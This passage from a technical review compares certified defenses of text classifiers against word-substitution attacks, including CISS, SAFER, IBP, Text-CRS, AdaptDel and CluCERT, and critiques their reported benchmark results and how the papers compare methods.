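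The two agree because professionals write half of the reviews with this content, just as they write half of all reviews. If the jargon version were three times as common as the plain one, professionals would write 70% of these reviews. The merged prediction would then be 0.48, while the interventional probability would stay at 0.40.

In this example, the encoder removes the effect of the jargon by mapping both versions to the same place. The training penalty encourages this only for rewordings that the substitution table allows. The causal reading is therefore more convincing for the encoder than for the noise, but it still requires the confounder to be unrelated to the content.

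### What the causal reading adds

None of these objections affects the certificates. Theorem 3 needs only Gaussian noise and a valid bound on how far a substitution can move the text's vector. Its proof uses neither N nor a causal graph, so it holds even if attackers exploit no confounder, the label causes the text, and the noise does not estimate a causal effect.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey by Kaddour and colleagues, accepts the causal reading. It credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that a classifier with Gaussian noise models p(y|do(x)) and is "therefore" robust to bounded attacks. The "therefore" is wrong because the robustness follows from the smoothing theorem alone. A few pages later, the survey reproduces Jin and colleagues' classification of tasks, which lists review sentiment among those where the label causes the text, but it doesn't connect this to CISS.

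A later certified defense for images uses data to find the causal features. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) train on several groups of images in which the misleading correlation has different strengths, and penalize the encoder for features whose relation to the label varies between groups. Like CISS, their method adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output, both during training and for certification. They tested it on colored digits, where each color went with one label in training and mostly with the other in the test. It classified 64.3% correctly, compared with 27.2% for the best of four other smoothing methods. It did worse without the penalty, which is evidence that the causal part of the method helps. Zhao and colleagues report no comparable test of CISS.

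The causal reading of CISS mainly gives a reason for adding noise to a representation of the content instead of to the words. If smoothing in the latent space removes the effects of confounders in general, CISS should resist attacks that it never saw in training, such as changes to sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction, but success would not confirm the causal account, because a classifier whose predictions change slowly across the latent space might resist such attacks for reasons unrelated to confounding.

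## What the experiments show, and how CISS compares

Zhao and colleagues tested CISS on Yelp and IMDB, where the task is to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. They compared it with IBP on a shallow convolutional network, SAFER on BERT, and BERT with no defense. For every method, the attacker could replace any number of words, using the substitution table of Jia and colleagues.

They also attacked the trained classifiers with ASCC, a program that treats each word as an adjustable blend of the words in its substitution set. It takes ten steps to search for the most harmful blends, then converts them into actual words.

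| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, under ASCC | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |
| IBP | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| BERT, undefended | – | 50.09% | – | 5.68% |

CISS certified about seven percentage points more than the runner-up on both datasets. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so the random choice of reviews can account for only about half a point of the gap there.

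The CISS certificates are also tight. On IMDB, CISS has a certified accuracy of 76.45% and an accuracy under attack of 78.29%, and its true robust accuracy lies between the two. For IBP, this range is more than six points wide. CISS leads IBP by 7.9 points in certified accuracy but by only 3.5 under attack, so more than half of its certified lead may come from a tighter proof rather than a more robust classifier.

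SAFER's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack are identical to the hundredth of a point on both datasets. If this were a real result, ASCC would have to defeat SAFER on every text that lacks a certificate. More likely, Zhao and colleagues didn't run the attack on SAFER and entered its certified accuracy instead. In that case, SAFER may do better under attack than the table shows.

### Why SAFER fell behind

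Zhao and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy against accuracy on unaltered texts. SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts had to drop from 96% to 82% for it to become more robust. These figures are probably for Yelp, since ordinary BERT scores only about 92% on IMDB. If so, SAFER certified nearly every text that it still classified correctly, so its weakness was its lower accuracy.

The table from Jia and colleagues links much of the vocabulary into one chain of synonyms. For neighboring words in that chain to share most of their possible replacements, SAFER must let each word turn into very many others, so BERT has to classify reviews full of unrelated words. CISS avoids this by adding its noise after the encoder has moved synonyms close together.

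The reason CISS beats IBP is less clear. The IBP baseline is a small network without language pretraining, whereas CISS has BERT behind its encoder, so the comparison mixes the effects of smoothing and BERT. Zhao and colleagues could have measured how much the noise contributes by putting BERT behind the same encoder without noise and attacking that system with ASCC, although it would have had no certificate.

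They also left out RanMASK, which they cite. It has no certificate for this attacker, but they could have measured its accuracy under attack. Both datasets are for two-class sentiment classification, where a shallow encoder can do well by relying on words like "excellent" and "awful". A task that depends on how two sentences relate would be a better test of whether the encoder discards too much.

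### Attacks outside the table

Zhao and colleagues tested the causal account's prediction with two attacks that CISS was not trained on, each combined with word substitution. The syntactic attack paraphrases a text by changing its grammatical structure and adds irrelevant sentences. The editing attack repeats, replaces and deletes words, with up to 10 edits on Yelp and 50 on IMDB.

| Dataset and attack | CISS | IBP | SAFER |
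|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, syntactic | 80.7% | 73.7% | 67.1% |
| Yelp, editing | 83.1% | 75.3% | 69.0% |
| IMDB, syntactic | 74.4% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| IMDB, editing | 74.3% | 67.1% | 66.2% |

CISS again leads by about seven points, which Zhao and colleagues credit to smoothing in the semantic space, but it had about the same lead in certified accuracy without these attacks. Under the syntactic attack on Yelp, CISS loses 9.9 points, IBP loses 10.1 and SAFER loses 13.5. IBP uses no noise, so noise can't be what limits the loss. CISS and IBP both have layers trained with interval bounds and SAFER doesn't, so the results fit the view that the encoder is responsible.

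This comparison assumes that the figures are certified accuracies, but Zhao and colleagues call them empirical robustness in the abstract and certified accuracy against word substitution in the table's caption. If the caption is right, they first paraphrased or edited each text and then certified the result against substitutions.

On IMDB, CISS loses about two points to the new attacks and IBP about one when measured against the certified scores. Measured against the ASCC scores, CISS loses about four points and IBP more than seven, so CISS doubles its lead over IBP from 3.5 to about seven points. That would be some evidence for CISS, though not for the noise in particular. The certified reading seems more natural, because under it all three methods lose similarly small amounts.

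### A test by a rival team

Zhang and colleagues ran CISS and SAFER as baselines for their method, Text-CRS, which certifies classifiers against four kinds of change, using a different kind of noise for each. For substitutions, it replaces words with random synonyms as SAFER does, but picks close synonyms more often than distant ones, so "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". For reordering, it shuffles words. For deletion, it drops random words. For insertion, it shuffles words and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors.

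The experiments used 500 test texts each from AG News, Amazon product reviews and IMDB, with 100,000 noisy copies per text for certification. The comparison with CISS covers only BERT, the one model for which CISS's code was available. The first three columns of results give the best certified accuracy across three noise levels. The last three give certified accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces the words that matter most to a classifier with synonyms.

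| Dataset | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS | SAFER, TextFooler | CISS, TextFooler | Text-CRS, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 86.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 71.4% | 93.6% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 75.4% | 90.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 25.6% | 84.4% |

CISS came last on every dataset. A score of 85% on 500 texts has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between CISS and SAFER on IMDB could be due to chance. The gaps on AG News and Amazon are too large for that.

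Text-CRS beat CISS and SAFER in all but two of the settings Zhang and colleagues tested, although they write that it won in all of them. At the highest noise level on IMDB, CISS certified 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%. On Amazon with an LSTM at low noise, SAFER beat Text-CRS by 0.2 points.

The certificates may also cover very different attackers. A CISS certificate covers every combination of substitutions in the table. Zhang and colleagues give no radius for their scores, and their algorithm returns a certificate whenever the winning label provably has more than half of the votes. For a confident vote, the radius of a Text-CRS substitution certificate is

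−ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε,

where p_A is the proven share of the winning label, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and ε is 0.1 at low noise. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius is only about 89.

Replacing a word with its closest synonym uses one unit of the radius, and replacing it with its eighth-closest uses eight. A radius of 89 therefore covers 11 replacements with eighth-closest synonyms, in reviews that average 215 words. Text-CRS got its 89.6% on IMDB at this noise level. CISS overtook Text-CRS at the highest noise level, where the radius can reach about 444. If Zhang and colleagues scored CISS with CISS's own certification code, CISS had to meet a harder standard.

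### The 25.6% and the 70-point gap

Zhang and colleagues tested all three defenses on TextFooler examples that had already fooled an undefended classifier, so the attack never adapted to any of the defenses. This makes the 25.6% for CISS on IMDB very odd.

On four other attacks, which reorder, insert or delete words, CISS classified between 24.8% and 33.0% of the IMDB examples correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the same paper reports that CISS certified 84.8% of ordinary IMDB reviews, and Zhao and colleagues found that it withstood 50 edits per review on 74.3% of their IMDB reviews. On AG News and Amazon, CISS classified 83.8% and 88.0% of the reordered texts correctly.

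Five quite different attacks gave similar results on one dataset, so a faulty IMDB model or mismatched text preprocessing seems more likely than a special weakness to synonyms. Frequent abstentions could also produce such scores. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the figure.

It also feeds into their headline comparison, in which Text-CRS has an average certified accuracy 70 points above that of CISS across the five attacks. CISS certified 57.5% of the TextFooler examples on average. It has no certificate for the other four attacks, so they count it as zero on each:

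(57.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 11.5.

Text-CRS averages 81.7%, which is 70.2 points higher than CISS. CISS guarantees nothing against inserted words, but most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks rather than from CISS's wrong predictions. When Zhang and colleagues count correct predictions on those four attacks instead, the gap shrinks to 22.8 points. The gap is about eight points on BERT without the strange IMDB results.

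### One method, very different scores

Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER on BERT and certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews. Zhang and colleagues, also using BERT, certified up to 86.4%. SAFER's inventors had reported 87.35%.

SAFER's scores probably differ mainly because the tests used different substitution tables. Zhang and colleagues used SAFER's own synonym sets and nearly reproduced the original score. Zhao and colleagues used the table of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated and which hurts SAFER for the reason given above. The missing radius may also have raised the score in the Text-CRS test, but it isn't needed to explain the difference, since the inventors' 87.35% already covered every substitution in their table.

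CISS shows the same pattern. It scores 76.45% on the harder table, seven points above SAFER, and 84.8% in the later test, 1.6 points below SAFER. SAFER's noise does little damage when the table has short, separate synonym groups, so CISS loses its main advantage.

Each team also ran its rivals' methods itself and found its own to be the best. Zhao and colleagues tuned CISS for certified accuracy, and authors rarely have a reason to tune a competitor's method as carefully. A neutral comparison would report all the methods in one table, test them against an attacker who may replace every word, and spend the same effort tuning each.

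### Certified defenses of 2025 and 2026

Newer defenses often certify against a small number of arbitrary changes instead of unlimited changes from a list. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, against a limited number of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens (words or fragments of words). The method doesn't need a synonym table. It classifies many copies of a text with random tokens deleted and takes a vote.

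AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, whereas earlier deletion methods removed the same share of every text. If texts average 200 tokens and the basic deletion rate is 90%, a 400-token text keeps about 40 tokens at the fixed rate but only about 20 under AdaptDel. Fewer of its shortened copies then contain an edited token, so the certificate covers more edits.

On four tasks, including IMDB reviews and spam detection, CISS raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lost at most two points of ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 200 tokens, each further substitution multiplies the number of texts by about ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only four or five more edits.

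The AdaptDel paper compares its method with an earlier fixed-rate method by the same authors and with RanMASK, but not with CISS. It does note that the certificates of methods like Text-CRS, which apply in the space of word vectors, typically fail to cover even a single arbitrary edit.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) certify GPT-3.5, a large language model they could only query. They first have a language model cut the input down to its most important words. Then they replace random words with synonyms, group the resulting texts by meaning, keep the largest group and take a vote. The average certificate covers 3.51 changed words on AG News, 1.58 on single sentences from film reviews and 1.16 on school mathematics problems, compared with 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 for RanMASK. They didn't test CISS either.

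These certificates apply to the shortened input, but an attacker changes the original text, and changing one word there might alter which words are kept. The proof also assumes that two texts produce the same noisy copy whenever all the words that differ between them have been replaced. But if the replacements are synonyms of the original words, different words can lead to different replacements. So the figures don't bound what an attacker can do to the full text.

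Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, again use synonym tables. They compute a growth bound matrix, whose entries limit how fast each output of a network can change with each input. Adding these entries to the training loss makes the network less sensitive to input changes. They apply this to convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of network for long sequences. For LSTMs and S4, the matrix covers only one step of the network, so a certificate for a whole review would have to chain the bounds across many steps.

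They claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, 16.7 points more than IBP. Both numbers match their results under one attack, PSO, where the LSTM scored 84.3% and IBP 67.6%. Another attack lowered the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8%. The 84.3% is therefore an empirical accuracy and can't be compared with the 76.45% that CISS certified.

Bouri and Saoud don't include CISS among their baselines, but they do include SAFER, and its results show why comparisons of this kind need caution. They report 9.5% accuracy for SAFER on BERT under TextFooler. Zhang and colleagues reported that SAFER certified 83.8% of TextFooler's IMDB examples, but the attack had prepared those examples against a different classifier.

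Among later methods, the part of Text-CRS that handles insertions uses noise most like that in CISS. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise directly to BERT's word vectors, which stay fixed during training, so no encoder learns to move synonyms closer together. At high noise on IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell to 50%, and they restored it to 84% only by first training the model with weak noise. The encoder in CISS can adapt its scale to the noise.

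Without such an encoder, the guarantee is also weak. A radius of 2 in BERT's vector space covers about 53% of random insertions when the inserted word is among the five closest to the word whose position it takes, and about 11% when it is among the 50 closest.
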